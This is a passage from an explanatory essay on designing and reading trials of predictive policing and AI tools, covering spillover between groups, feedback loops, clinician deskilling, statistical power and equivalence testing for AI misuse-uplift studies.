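Without the meetings, the commanders ran two different programmes. One commander, who had two of the forecast districts, put two officers in each car, excused them from routine calls and had them ask residents about property crime. The other commander, who had the third district, used single officers who also answered calls, and concentrated on drugs and truancy. In the first four months, crime in the first commander's districts was 35% lower than in their matched comparison districts. RAND warns against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because it ran 18 tests on the same data and equally large gaps had appeared between the two groups in earlier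 years, before the forecasts began.

The groups weren't fully separate either. The second commander was also in charge of one of the comparison districts, and both commanders ran short of volunteers and borrowed officers from elsewhere. RAND thought any ideas that spread this way would have had a limited effect. A more basic problem was that officers may have learned little from the forecasts. The marked cells hardly changed from month to month, and officers told RAND's observers that they already knew where the hot spots were.

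### Three ways to patrol a forecast in Philadelphia

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, asked what police should do with a forecast once they have it. They sorted twenty districts into five groups of four with similar levels of crime and deprivation, and assigned one district in each group to each of four conditions:

- Supervisors told officers at roll-call which areas the software had marked.
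- Officers got the same briefing, and a marked police car with uniformed officers patrolled only those areas.
- Officers got the same briefing, and an unmarked car patrolled only those areas.
- Policing continued as usual, and nobody in the district had access to the software.

Every day, the software marked three cells, each about the size of a city block, in each district. The property crime phase ran from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. in the summer of 2015. The researchers then randomised the districts again for a winter phase on violent crime.

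Two compromises made the forecasts less accurate than they could have been. The software had to mark three cells even in quiet districts, and it varied its choices slightly because officers in another city had complained of boredom. The patrols were also lighter than planned. The cars had no tracking devices, so researchers rode along on 101 shifts. In the property crime phase, at least half of the cars they observed spent only about three and a half hours of an eight-hour shift in their target areas.

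With marked cars, property crime in the target areas was 31% lower than in the control districts, but the 95% interval ran from 73% lower to 78% higher. The target areas in the five control districts had only 68 property crimes in the whole phase, so a 31% reduction would be about 21 fewer crimes. Briefings alone and unmarked cars showed no reduction. The control areas had just 24 violent crimes in the winter phase, too few to draw conclusions about violence. None of the researchers had a financial interest in the software, although one was the deputy police commissioner responsible for patrols.

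### Why the results seem to conflict

*Micro Places*, a catalogue of policing studies kept by CEBCP, a research centre at George Mason University, rates the Los Angeles trial "effective" and records "no evidence of an effect" for Shreveport. The two ratings rest on different comparisons, so they don't show that Los Angeles had better software.

| Result | What the police did in the comparison | What the difference measures |
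|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 7.4% reduction | No patrol in the boxes, as estimated by an equation | Patrol time in places the algorithm chose |
| Los Angeles, direct comparison | The same kind of patrol in boxes that analysts chose | The algorithm's choice of places against the analysts' |
| Shreveport | Overtime patrols at recent clusters of crime | Forecasts, tactics, supervision and hours combined |
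| Philadelphia, 31% reduction | Ordinary policing | A dedicated car in places the software chose |

Only the direct comparison in Los Angeles tests the forecast against a human baseline, because it alone kept the officers, tactics and maps the same apart from who chose the boxes. Crime was almost the same whether the forecast or a person chose them, which is consistent with the Shreveport result. Shreveport was meant to be a similar test, but its district commanders also differed in how they used their officers. In Philadelphia the researchers measured crime in forecast areas in all twenty districts, so the comparison shows the effect of adding a car to a forecast area. A car might have had the same effect in areas picked by an analyst.

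None of these trials shows that a forecast reduces crime more than a person's map does. *Was the pope to blame?*, a follow-up to the Philadelphia trial, quotes a similar judgement from the US National Academies that predictive policing remains difficult to distinguish from ordinary hot spots policing, in which officers concentrate on places with a record of crime. A trial could separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of patrol by randomising both whether software or a person chooses the areas and whether each area gets a dedicated car. Any benefit the car brought in both kinds of area would be due to patrol, and only the extra benefit in the areas chosen by software would be due to the forecast.

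### When crime moves next door

Suppose two neighbouring districts each have 100 burglaries a month. Extra patrols in one district reduce its burglaries by 20, but ten of those happen next door instead, which criminologists call displacement. The districts now have 80 and 110 burglaries. Comparing them suggests that the patrols prevented 30 burglaries, but the city as a whole has only ten fewer.

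Patrols can also protect the streets around them, which is called diffusion of benefits. If burglars avoid both districts and the neighbour's total falls to 95, the patrols seem to have prevented 15 burglaries when they prevented 25. Comparing the two districts can therefore overstate or understate the effect, and the comparison does not show which has happened.

RAND notes that earlier research more often found diffusion than displacement, but most of that research comes from rich countries. EGAP's *Hot Spots & Place-Based Policing* summarises a review in which only four of the 65 studies took place in the Global South. *Place Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports a very large experiment in Bogotá that tested more intensive policing and better city services. Crime, especially property crime, moved nearby in this case, however, so a smaller trial that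 looked only at the patrolled streets could have reported a success. The researchers could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2 to 3%, although there were signs of a 5% fall in homicide and rape.

One remedy is a buffer zone, a strip between the two groups that researchers leave out of both. It has to be wider than the distance over which crime moves, which nobody knows in advance, and it leaves fewer places for the trial. Another remedy is a comparison group further away. Munyo and Rossi used one to study police-monitored cameras in Montevideo. Crime fell by about 20% in the monitored areas compared with places outside the city, and it also fell in unmonitored parts of the city. Using those unmonitored parts as the comparison group would have understated the cameras' effect. But places outside a city differ from it in other ways, which can also bias the comparison.

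Ratcliffe and colleagues counted crime in the neighbouring cells as part of the target area, rather than treating those cells as a buffer, because officers could not stay within a single block on one-way streets. This also meant that a burglary that moved one block away still counted. To check for displacement in time, they looked at the eight hours after each shift. After shifts with marked cars, those hours were about 40% less likely to include a property crime, which suggests that the benefit lasted, although this too could have been chance.

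### Offices, classrooms and laboratories

Trials of AI assistance face the same problems when participants work together. Diffusion occurs when they share prompts, code and answers. If a programmer with an AI writes a useful script and gives it to a colleague in the control group, the colleague speeds up and the measured effect shrinks. Displacement can occur if the programmer with the AI produces twice as many changes and colleagues without it have to review them. Their own work slows down, which makes the AI look better than it is. The resemblance to policing is even closer in a sales team, where a salesperson with an AI may win customers from one without.

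The usual answer is cluster randomisation, which assigns whole teams, classes or laboratories so that people who share things are in the same group. The cost is precision. People in the same team tend to get similar results, so each extra person adds less information. With $n$ people in teams of $m$, the trial is worth about as much as one with

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

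separate individuals, where $\rho$ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between teams. If 200 programmers work in 20 teams of ten and $\rho$ is 0.2, the trial is only as informative as one with about 71 unconnected programmers. A company that tries out an AI in one department and uses another as the control has just two clusters. It can't separate the effect of the AI from any other difference between the departments, however many people work in them.

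Clusters need to match how people work. Two teams that edit the same code make as poor a comparison as two adjoining police districts, and a manager in charge of both is in the same position as the Shreveport commander. A teacher who has one class with an AI tutor and one without creates the same problem, since the teacher may pick up good explanations from the tutor and use them in both classes. Randomising schools avoids this but requires far more pupils. If a teacher marks pupils against one another, those without the tutor will get lower marks when the others improve, even if they have learned as much as they would have otherwise.

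Researchers can also measure the sharing rather than try to prevent it. They randomly assign teams to have none, half or all of their members use the AI, then randomly choose who gets it in the mixed teams. Suppose people in teams without the AI each finish ten tasks a week. In the mixed teams, users finish 13 and non-users nine, because the non-users spend more time on reviews. In teams where everyone has the AI, people finish 11.5, because everyone has more to review. Comparing users with non-users within mixed teams, as an ordinary trial would, would show a gain of four tasks a week per person, but the company would gain 1.5 per person by giving everyone the AI.

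Randomising by day is cheaper and works for a tool such as a meeting transcriber. For a general assistant, it has the same drawback as randomising case by case, because people remember what they learned from the AI even after a buffer day. People can also rearrange their work. A programmer who knows on Tuesday that the AI will be available on Wednesday can put off the tasks it does best. Wednesday then looks more productive than Tuesday, even if the week's output hasn't changed. Researchers can limit this by fixing the day's tasks before anyone learns whether the AI will be available.

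In laboratory trials of dangerous capabilities, participants may share benches and machines as well as advice. If the AI group works faster and occupies the equipment, the control group falls behind for reasons unrelated to skill. Researchers can prevent this by using separate rooms or sessions, but they need to run several sessions with AI and several without, assigned at random. With only one of each, a broken machine or a better instructor in one session could account for the whole difference. If participants work in teams, each team counts as one result, so ten teams of five give ten results to compare, not 50.

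## When the tool changes the data and the baseline

Patrols can change the forecasts as well as the crime rate, because officers record offences in the places where the forecasts send them. This happens in four steps:

1. Software predicts where crime will happen.
2. Commanders send officers there.
3. The officers record the crimes they find.
4. The software learns from those records and makes the next prediction.

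A feedback effect is a change that using the tool causes in later data or behaviour. The tool can also change the people who serve as the human baseline. A short trial can miss these effects because they build up over time and can reach the control group.

### Two districts with the same crime rate

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a recorded crime, and its colour shows the district. Every day the police draw a ball at random, send an officer to that district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. A district with 60% of the records therefore has a 60% chance of getting the next visit.

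Suppose districts A and B have the same crime rate, but A starts with 60 crime records and B with 40 because officers used to patrol A more. Each month, 100 patrols are divided between the districts in proportion to their records. Each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district.

| Month | Records at start (A, B) | Patrols (A, B) | Crimes found (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 6, 4 |
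| 2 | 66, 44 | 60, 40 | 6, 4 |
| 3 | 72, 48 | 60, 40 | 6, 4 |

Every month A seems to have 50% more crime than B, and the new records seem to confirm the forecast, but the only real difference is the number of patrols.

In the urn model, chance also moves the shares, especially early on. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting records, here $\text{Beta}(60, 40)$. It has a 95% chance of settling between about 50% and 69%. With starting records of 6 and 4, the range would be about 30% to 86%. The correct share is 50%, but collecting more data in the same way does not bring the model closer to it.

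If the crime rates differ even slightly, as in Ensign and colleagues' example of 10% and 11%, the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. But if both districts start with 50 records and all records are kept, the 11% district would typically get 90% of the patrols only after more than a trillion recorded crimes. The shift can happen much faster when the software uses only recent data. In one simulation, 1% of the records were removed each day and the crime rates came from estimated drug use in two parts of Oakland, California. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model ended up sending almost all patrols to one area, which should have received 57%.

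The proposed correction discards more of the crimes that officers find in heavily patrolled places. If A gets 60% of the patrols, the software ignores 60% of the crimes found there and 40% of those found in B. In the example, that leaves 2.4 of the six crimes in A and 2.4 of the four in B, so two districts with equal crime now add equally to the records. A's share falls to 59.5% after one month and about 52% after 100 months. It falls slowly because A's 20 extra starting records stay in the data. Another method keeps every crime but divides each district's count by its share of patrols, which gives 10 for both districts ($6/0.6 = 4/0.4 = 10$).

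Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because residents can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If the software weights reported and discovered crimes equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of the patrols, close to the correct 57%. But this assumes that residents everywhere report the same share of crimes. If people in one district distrust the police and rarely call, even the corrected model may learn the wrong rates.

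### Drug records in Oakland and arrests in Los Angeles

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's algorithm, which had been tested in Los Angeles, on Oakland's police records of drug crime. They compared the results with drug-use estimates from a national health survey, which did not depend on where officers patrolled. Estimated drug use was similar across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than other places. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

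Lum and Isaac then simulated feedback by adding 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm would have sent police. Its predictions increasingly concentrated crime in those places. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows how the algorithm would respond if extra patrols found extra crime, but not how much extra crime real patrols would find.

PredPol objected that it does not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that other crime records can be biased too, since some neighbourhoods report more crime than others. That is a fair point about bias in general, but it doesn't show how strong the feedback loop would be for burglary, which the police mostly learn about from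 victims.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared real arrests on the algorithm days and analyst days of the Los Angeles trial and found no significant difference in their racial mix. In the Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 67% of the Black, Latino and white people arrested on algorithm days and 66% on analyst days.

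Inside the marked boxes, arrests nearly doubled, from 169 on analyst days to 326 on algorithm days, after adjusting for the number of days. Arrests per reported crime did not rise, so the increase probably came from the algorithm choosing places with more crime. Evidence about race is weaker here because there were fewer arrests. In Southwest's boxes, the Black share of arrests was 76% on algorithm days and 70% on analyst days, with a margin of error of about 11 points on the difference.

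This trial could not rule out a feedback loop, because whatever officers recorded on an algorithm day could influence the analyst's map later. The analysts may also have been biased. The Markup (2021) describes the study as the work of PredPol's founders and says their point was that the software was no worse than the analysts. The algorithm was trained on reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, not on arrests. Brantingham and colleagues themselves warn that pessimism may be warranted if a police force uses arrests or personal information instead.

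### Chicago's list of people at risk

In March 2013, the Chicago police gave their district commanders a list of 426 people whom a statistical model rated at high risk of being murdered. The model counted the homicide victims among the people each person had been arrested with, and among those people's own co-arrestees. Commanders received little guidance on how to use this Strategic Subject List, and most told their officers to make contact with the people on it.

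The police refused to choose people for the list at random. So Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared people on the list with unlisted people who had similar risk scores and arrest histories. This comparison is weaker than a randomised trial, particularly because police staff had used their own intelligence to decide who went on the list and may have chosen people they already suspected of violence.

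Over the following year, three of the 426 were murdered, and the list had no detectable effect on the chance of being shot or killed. The estimated chance of being shot was 20% lower among listed people, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 63% lower to 75% higher. However, listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That figure is based on only nine arrested people from the list and five from the comparison group, and its interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.7.

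The police told Saunders and colleagues that when a shooting happened, officers looked for suspects on the list. This could raise arrests of listed people without any change in violence. Suppose four people on the list and four similar people off it each shoot someone. If the police usually solve one shooting in four, but solve three in four when the suspect is on the list, they will arrest three listed people and one unlisted person. Judging by arrests, the listed people would seem more dangerous, or the list would seem to have made them more violent, although both groups committed the same number of shootings.

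Saunders and colleagues thought it unlikely that the list had provoked shootings, but they could not rule it out. They had no shooting date for four of the nine arrests, and one of the other five arrests was for a shooting that happened before the list existed.

An outcome that police action produces is therefore a poor measure of a police tool. The same problem can affect claims about accuracy. The model's developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that count included people whom officers arrested because they were on the list, the model would look more accurate than it was.

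It is harder for a list to inflate the number of recorded murders, but a simple before-and-after comparison would still have misled the city. Murders fell by an estimated 3.9 a month after the list began. When Saunders and colleagues repeated the analysis using each of the six previous months as a false start date, they found falls of 4.1 to 6.3 a month, so the decline had started before the list. Chicago ended the programme in 2019. According to the R Street Institute, the city's inspector general had criticised it for unreliable scores and for penalising people over arrests that never led to a conviction.

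### Designing a study around feedback

Researchers should choose an outcome that the tool does not help generate. For a list like Chicago's, hospital records of gunshot wounds would be better than arrests. For software that helps doctors find growths in the bowel, the number of growths they find is a useful early measure, but cancer is the outcome that matters. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy*, a 2026 review, reports that much of the extra detection is of very small growths, and that no randomised trial has yet shown a fall in cancer.

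They should also keep the tool out of a random share of cases, called holdouts. Suppose a police force runs 2,000 patrols a month and sends 5% of them to random places. If a tenth of those patrols find a crime, the force can estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points after a month and 2 points after a year. It can then check its forecasts against records that the forecasts did not shape. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants could get around selective labels by interviewing a few rejected applicants chosen at random. Holdouts can be costly or harmful in medicine, so a hospital might restrict them to cases where doctors reasonably disagree about whether the AI helps.

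A study also needs to run long enough for the software to learn from its own results several times. If the control group's data go into the same software, the two groups will influence each other. Researchers can prevent this by giving each group its own copy and retraining it only on that group's records.

### Doctors before and after AI

Holdout cases keep some data free of the tool's influence, but they do not protect the skills of the people who handle them. A doctor who usually works with AI may perform differently on the few patients examined without it.

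*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines this at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers recorded how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

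| Period | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. A trial that began after the AI arrived would compare only the last two rows and find a benefit of 2.9 points. But detection with AI was still 3.1 points below the original level:

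$$\underbrace{25.3-28.4}_{\text{total change}} = \underbrace{(25.3-22.4)}_{\text{effect a trial would find}} + \underbrace{(22.4-28.4)}_{\text{change in the baseline}}$$

Neither the 2.9-point benefit nor the 3.1-point fall is statistically significant. Even so, Budzyń and colleagues warn that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI if their control groups had lost skill in the same way.

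There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 after. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the doctors may have been more tired. He also questioned whether doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, though their habits might change that quickly.

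The patients differed too. The study adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was missing in 37% of cases. The clinic with the highest detection rate at the start, 39.7%, had the largest fall, as we would expect if its early result had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when AI reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and give more attention to other parts of the examination. They recommend practising regularly with the AI off and checking performance separately with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than give a definitive answer.

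Other results are more reassuring. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors. When they worked without AI, those who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the rest showed no significant change. The Japanese researchers suggest in *Reply to Henry and East* that some doctors may have learned from the AI. If so, the AI also improved their unaided results, and using those results as the baseline would understate its benefit. The review of colorectal cancer research mentioned above also cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. Given these findings, the headline of *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), which calls early results "not good", is too confident for colonoscopy.

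Researchers could randomly choose which clinics get AI now and which get it a year later. At the end of that year, before the second group gets AI, doctors in both groups would work without it for a few weeks. The difference between the groups would show how exposure to AI had changed doctors' unaided skill. Budzyń and colleagues propose randomised crossover trials, but these need care because a doctor who starts with AI can't undo that exposure.

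### Control groups recruited today

A control group recruited today differs from one recruited before AI was common, even if nobody in it uses AI during the study. Some people will have learned from AI, and others will have stopped practising the tasks it now does for them. Volunteers may also be unusual, as METR found with its developer trial.

Taking AI away from people who depend on it can also lower their output by more than AI first raised it. Suppose a programmer finished 10 tasks a week before AI, finishes 13 with it, and manages only 8 when a trial takes it away. The trial would find that AI raises output by 63%, although the programmer's output has risen only 30% since before AI. The 63% figure is useful to an employer deciding whether to cancel a subscription, at least until the programmer gets back into practice, but the 30% figure is closer to what people usually mean when they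 ask how much more productive AI has made programmers.

In misuse studies, the bias could go the other way. A novice who has spent two years asking a chatbot about biology brings that knowledge into the control group, even if the study blocks access to AI. The study would then understate how much AI in general has improved novices' abilities.

### When the reference point keeps moving

Comparing each new model only with the last can hide a large total gain, as in the earlier example of five models. The margin of error makes the gain even easier to miss. Suppose 20% of people could complete a task before AI, and four new models, released a year apart, each raise that by 6 percentage points, to a final 44%. Each year, researchers compare the new model with the previous one, using 200 people per group. The margin of error is 8 to 10 points, so they would typically detect no difference in any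 year. They would easily detect the 24-point rise if they compared the latest model with no AI.

A moving baseline can also hide a decline. In the invented figures below, doctors lose some unaided skill each year, and a new trial compares their work with and without AI.

| Year | Detection without AI | Detection with AI | Trial result | AI-assisted detection compared with the original 28% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
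| 1 | 28% | 31% | +3 points | +3 points |
| 2 | 25% | 28% | +3 points | 0 |
| 3 | 22% | 25% | +3 points | −3 points |

Every trial correctly finds that AI helps the doctors practicing that year, but by the third year, patients examined with AI are worse off than patients were before AI was introduced.

To avoid this, an organisation should measure unaided performance before it introduces a tool and repeat the measurement in later years. It should keep the original test materials, the scoring rules and, where possible, a frozen copy of the first model. A developer can then compare each new model with both its predecessor and the original baseline. If the organisation has already introduced the tool, people who have never used it can provide a partial substitute, but they may differ from users in other ways. Old records can also help if the cases and the way people recorded them have not changed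 much.

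## Sample size and how to read a null result

A trial that compares the right groups on the right outcome can still include too few people to detect an effect. It will then probably produce a null result, which a developer may take as evidence that a model is safe, or an employer as evidence that a tool is useless.

### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a significance threshold of 5%, meaning that a tool with no effect would appear to have one in 5% of trials. If the success rate is $p_0$ without the AI and $p_1$ with it, each group needs about

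$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, a trial needs $7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.16)/0.01 = 196$ people per group. A rise from 5% to 10% is also a doubling, but detecting it takes about 430 per group, because the difference is half as large and the formula squares it.

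Few uplift studies are that big. Only three of the 16 that Paskov and colleagues covered had more than 1,000 participants. A trial of the median size, with 110 participants split evenly between two groups, has 80% power only if the AI raises the success rate from 10% to about 31%.

People who ignore their assignment increase the required sample size further. If AI use differs by only 60 percentage points between the groups, as in the earlier example, a trial needs $1/0.6^2$, or about 2.8, times as many people to detect the same complier effect. The requirement rises from 196 people per group to about 545.

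Randomising teams of $m$ people also multiplies the required number by $1 + (m - 1)\rho$, the divisor in the earlier formula for cluster randomisation. Statisticians call this factor the design effect and $\rho$ the intraclass correlation. With teams of six and $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is 1.5, so a trial needs 294 people (49 teams) per group instead of 196. Making the teams larger adds little information. A team of six provides as much information as four unconnected people, and a team of 60 as much as about nine. A team of any size provides no more than $1/\rho$ unconnected people would, which here is ten.

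### Why the Philadelphia trial could hardly succeed

The Philadelphia patrol trial had only five districts in each condition, and its property crime phase ended after 90 days because Pope Francis's visit to the city in September 2015 took up so much police time. In *Was the pope to blame?*, Ralph Taylor and Jerry Ratcliffe, who had both worked on the trial, asked whether a different design could have detected the effect of marked police cars.

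In the control districts, the areas highlighted by the software had at least one property crime on 3.3% of daily shifts, compared with 1.3% in the districts with marked cars, a fall of 60%. (The 31% fall reported earlier also counted neighbouring cells.) Over five districts and 90 days, those percentages amount to 15 and 6 shifts. Taylor and Ratcliffe used both a standard formula and simulations based on the trial's crime records to estimate its power to detect a 60% fall, then repeated both estimates for several imaginary trials.

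| Design | Power, formula | Power, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The trial as run | 14% | 25% |
| 180 days instead of 90 | 14% | 24% |
| Marked cars in 15 districts instead of five | 24% | 36% |
| A city the size of London, with 46 districts in the comparison instead of ten | 32% | 63% |
| Marked areas 5 times as large | 36% | over 99% |
| Marked areas 10 times as large | 63% | over 99% |
| Marked areas 15 times as large | 85% | over 99% |

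On these figures, the trial's short length was not to blame for its low statistical power. The formula's results imply a design effect of about 13, so the 450 district-days in each group carried only as much information as about 34 independent ones. Doubling the trial's length would have raised that to about 36. The simulation seems to confirm this, but it was almost bound to, because Taylor and Ratcliffe created the second 90 days by copying the first. Real extra days would have averaged out some of the chance variation in the first 90, so a longer trial might have helped more than the table suggests.

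The results for larger areas are optimistic because they depend on crime rising in proportion to the area and on one car protecting an area 15 times as large just as well as the smaller one. Taylor and Ratcliffe acknowledge both problems and calculate that with areas five times as large, the simulated trial would still have 84% power to detect a 35% fall in crime.

The 60% fall is also a poor basis for these calculations because it is the trial's own estimate and rests on 21 shifts. If marked cars really reduce such shifts by 20%, the formula gives the trial about 7% power, just above the 5% chance of a false alarm. Researchers should calculate power before a study begins, using the smallest effect that would matter.

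### When the baseline guess is wrong

A power calculation also depends on a guess about how the control group will do. That guess was badly wrong in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues. From pilot work, they expected 18.8% of novices to complete three core laboratory tasks with the internet alone, and 40.4% with language models. They needed about 75 people per group to detect that difference with 90% power, and they enrolled 153 in total.

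Only five of the 76 people in the control group and four of the 77 with language models completed the tasks. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at such low rates, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. It would have needed about 400 people per group for 80% power. Experts and professional forecasters had also overestimated the success rate, predicting 12% and 27%.

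A larger pilot might have revealed the problem. Researchers can also check the combined success rate partway through, without looking at the groups separately, and recruit more people if it is lower than expected. That is harder in a laboratory trial where everyone starts on the same day.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the usual rules on sample size apply less strictly when a study aims to describe how people work with AI rather than to test a hypothesis, although larger studies still reveal more. This is reasonable for learning where novices get stuck, but a developer can't use a small descriptive study to claim that a model adds little risk.

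### "No effect detected" and "no effect that matters"

Whether a null result is reassuring depends on which effects the trial ruled out. Suppose a government decides that a rise of 5 percentage points in the success rate would matter. The table shows three invented trials.

| People per group | Success without AI, with AI | 90% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10%, 10% | −10 to +10 points | The effect could be large in either direction |
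| 1,000 | 10%, 10% | −2 to +2 points | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 20,000 | 10%, 11% | +0.5 to +1.5 points | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |

The first two trials found no difference, but only the second rules out an effect of 5 points. The third is still reassuring, even though it found a statistically significant effect.

Statisticians call this approach equivalence testing. Researchers choose the smallest effect that matters, $\delta$, before they see any data. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects of $+\delta$ or higher and one to rule out effects of $-\delta$ or lower. If each test uses a 5% threshold, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. A developer making a safety claim needs only the upper test, because it isn't a safety concern if the model makes attackers less effective.

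Ruling out small effects takes many people. If the true success rate is 10% with or without AI, a trial needs about 445 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 5 percentage points.

A result of zero successes can be especially misleading. If none of ten people completes a dangerous task with a model, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% upper limit). To show that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to see no successes among about 300 people.

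Fixing $\delta$ in advance keeps people from choosing a threshold to suit the result. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), a team led by Amazon researchers, recommend deciding beforehand what counts as "material" uplift in planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Their definition requires the effect to be statistically significant and large enough to be meaningful. A rule like this also needs a minimum sample size, because a small study will rarely find a significant effect even if the model is dangerous.

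### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis can estimate the probability that the effect exceeds the threshold, which a decision-maker is more likely to want to know. It starts from a prior, a description of which effects seem plausible before the study, and updates it with the data. With a prior that treats every success rate as equally plausible, the biology trial's counts give a probability of about 7% that access to language models at least doubled the completion rate. That is more informative than "no significant difference", but with nine completions in total, a different prior could change the estimate noticeably.

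Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five laboratory tasks in a more elaborate model. They assumed that the effects on different tasks were related but not identical, so the tasks with many successes helped to estimate the effect on those with few. They estimated that access multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The analysis makes a very large effect unlikely, but the researchers designed it after seeing how few people had finished.

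### Which mistake costs more

An employer who wrongly concludes that an AI tool works wastes money on subscriptions until someone notices. Wrongly concluding that a model doesn't help attackers could contribute to a catastrophe, while a false alarm would lead to delay or unnecessary safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore argue that misuse studies should have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, and should use equivalence tests when they find no significant effect.

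Their example of such an effect is a fivefold increase in success. If 5% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs about 76 people per group to have 95% power to detect a rise to 25%. Detecting a rise to 10% with the same power would take about 715 per group. Using a fivefold threshold keeps the trial small enough to afford, but the trial could miss a doubling in the number of capable attackers, which many governments would want to know about.

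*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI's effects, because early false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. In the example of a rise from 10% to 20%, the stricter threshold increases the required sample from 196 to about 333 per group. With only 196 per group, power falls from 80% to about 50%.

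The stricter threshold makes sense for a headline claim that AI raises productivity, but in a misuse study it would make a dangerous effect easier to miss. Corrections for testing many outcomes involve the same tradeoff. Testing 12 outcomes in each of four subgroups at the 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average, but a strict correction could hide a real risk. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without the correction.

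The burden of proof should fall on whoever makes the claim. If a company claims that a tool is worth buying, it should show that the whole interval lies above the gain needed to cover the tool's cost. A developer that claims a model adds little risk should show that the whole interval lies below the smallest dangerous effect.

### Getting more information from each person

Researchers can make a trial more precise without recruiting more people, for example by giving each person several tasks. Suppose each person does eight tasks, and the correlation between one person's results on any two of them is 0.3. If each person does all eight with the AI or all eight without it, the trial needs about 39% as many people as one with a single task each. If researchers instead randomly choose which of each person's tasks are done with the AI, the trial needs only about 9% as many, because differences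 in ability between people cancel out. The 9% figure assumes that the AI helps everyone equally and that nobody applies lessons from the AI to the tasks they do without it.

Testing participants' ability before the trial can also reduce the number of participants needed. If the test scores have a correlation of $r$ with the final results, adjusting for them multiplies the required sample size by $1 - r^2$, so a correlation of 0.7 cuts it roughly in half.

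A prior measurement can't replace a control group, though. Gupta and colleagues had one group write an attack plan without a model on the first day and revise it with a model on the second, then measured how much each plan improved. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the improvement could also have come from spending a second day on it. A control group that revised with only a search engine would have shown how much of the improvement came from the model.

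Measuring partial progress is useful when few people finish. In the biology trial, the number of steps people completed gave much more information than the nine completions of the whole task. Researchers should choose the steps beforehand and consider whether they matter, because progress on easy early steps may not make the final outcome more likely.

### How little one trial settles

Pooling several trials can also increase precision, but the trials may not all estimate the same effect. Suppose five trials each have a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 10 points. The average of their estimates has a standard error of 4.5 points if the true effect is the same in all five, but 6.3 points if true effects vary between trials with a standard deviation of 10 points.

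This variation affects the interpretation of a single trial too. METR's first trial, in 2025, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The interval covers chance within that trial. It does not cover how the effect might differ with other programmers, projects or tools. A simple model separates the two:

$$y = \mu + b + e.$$

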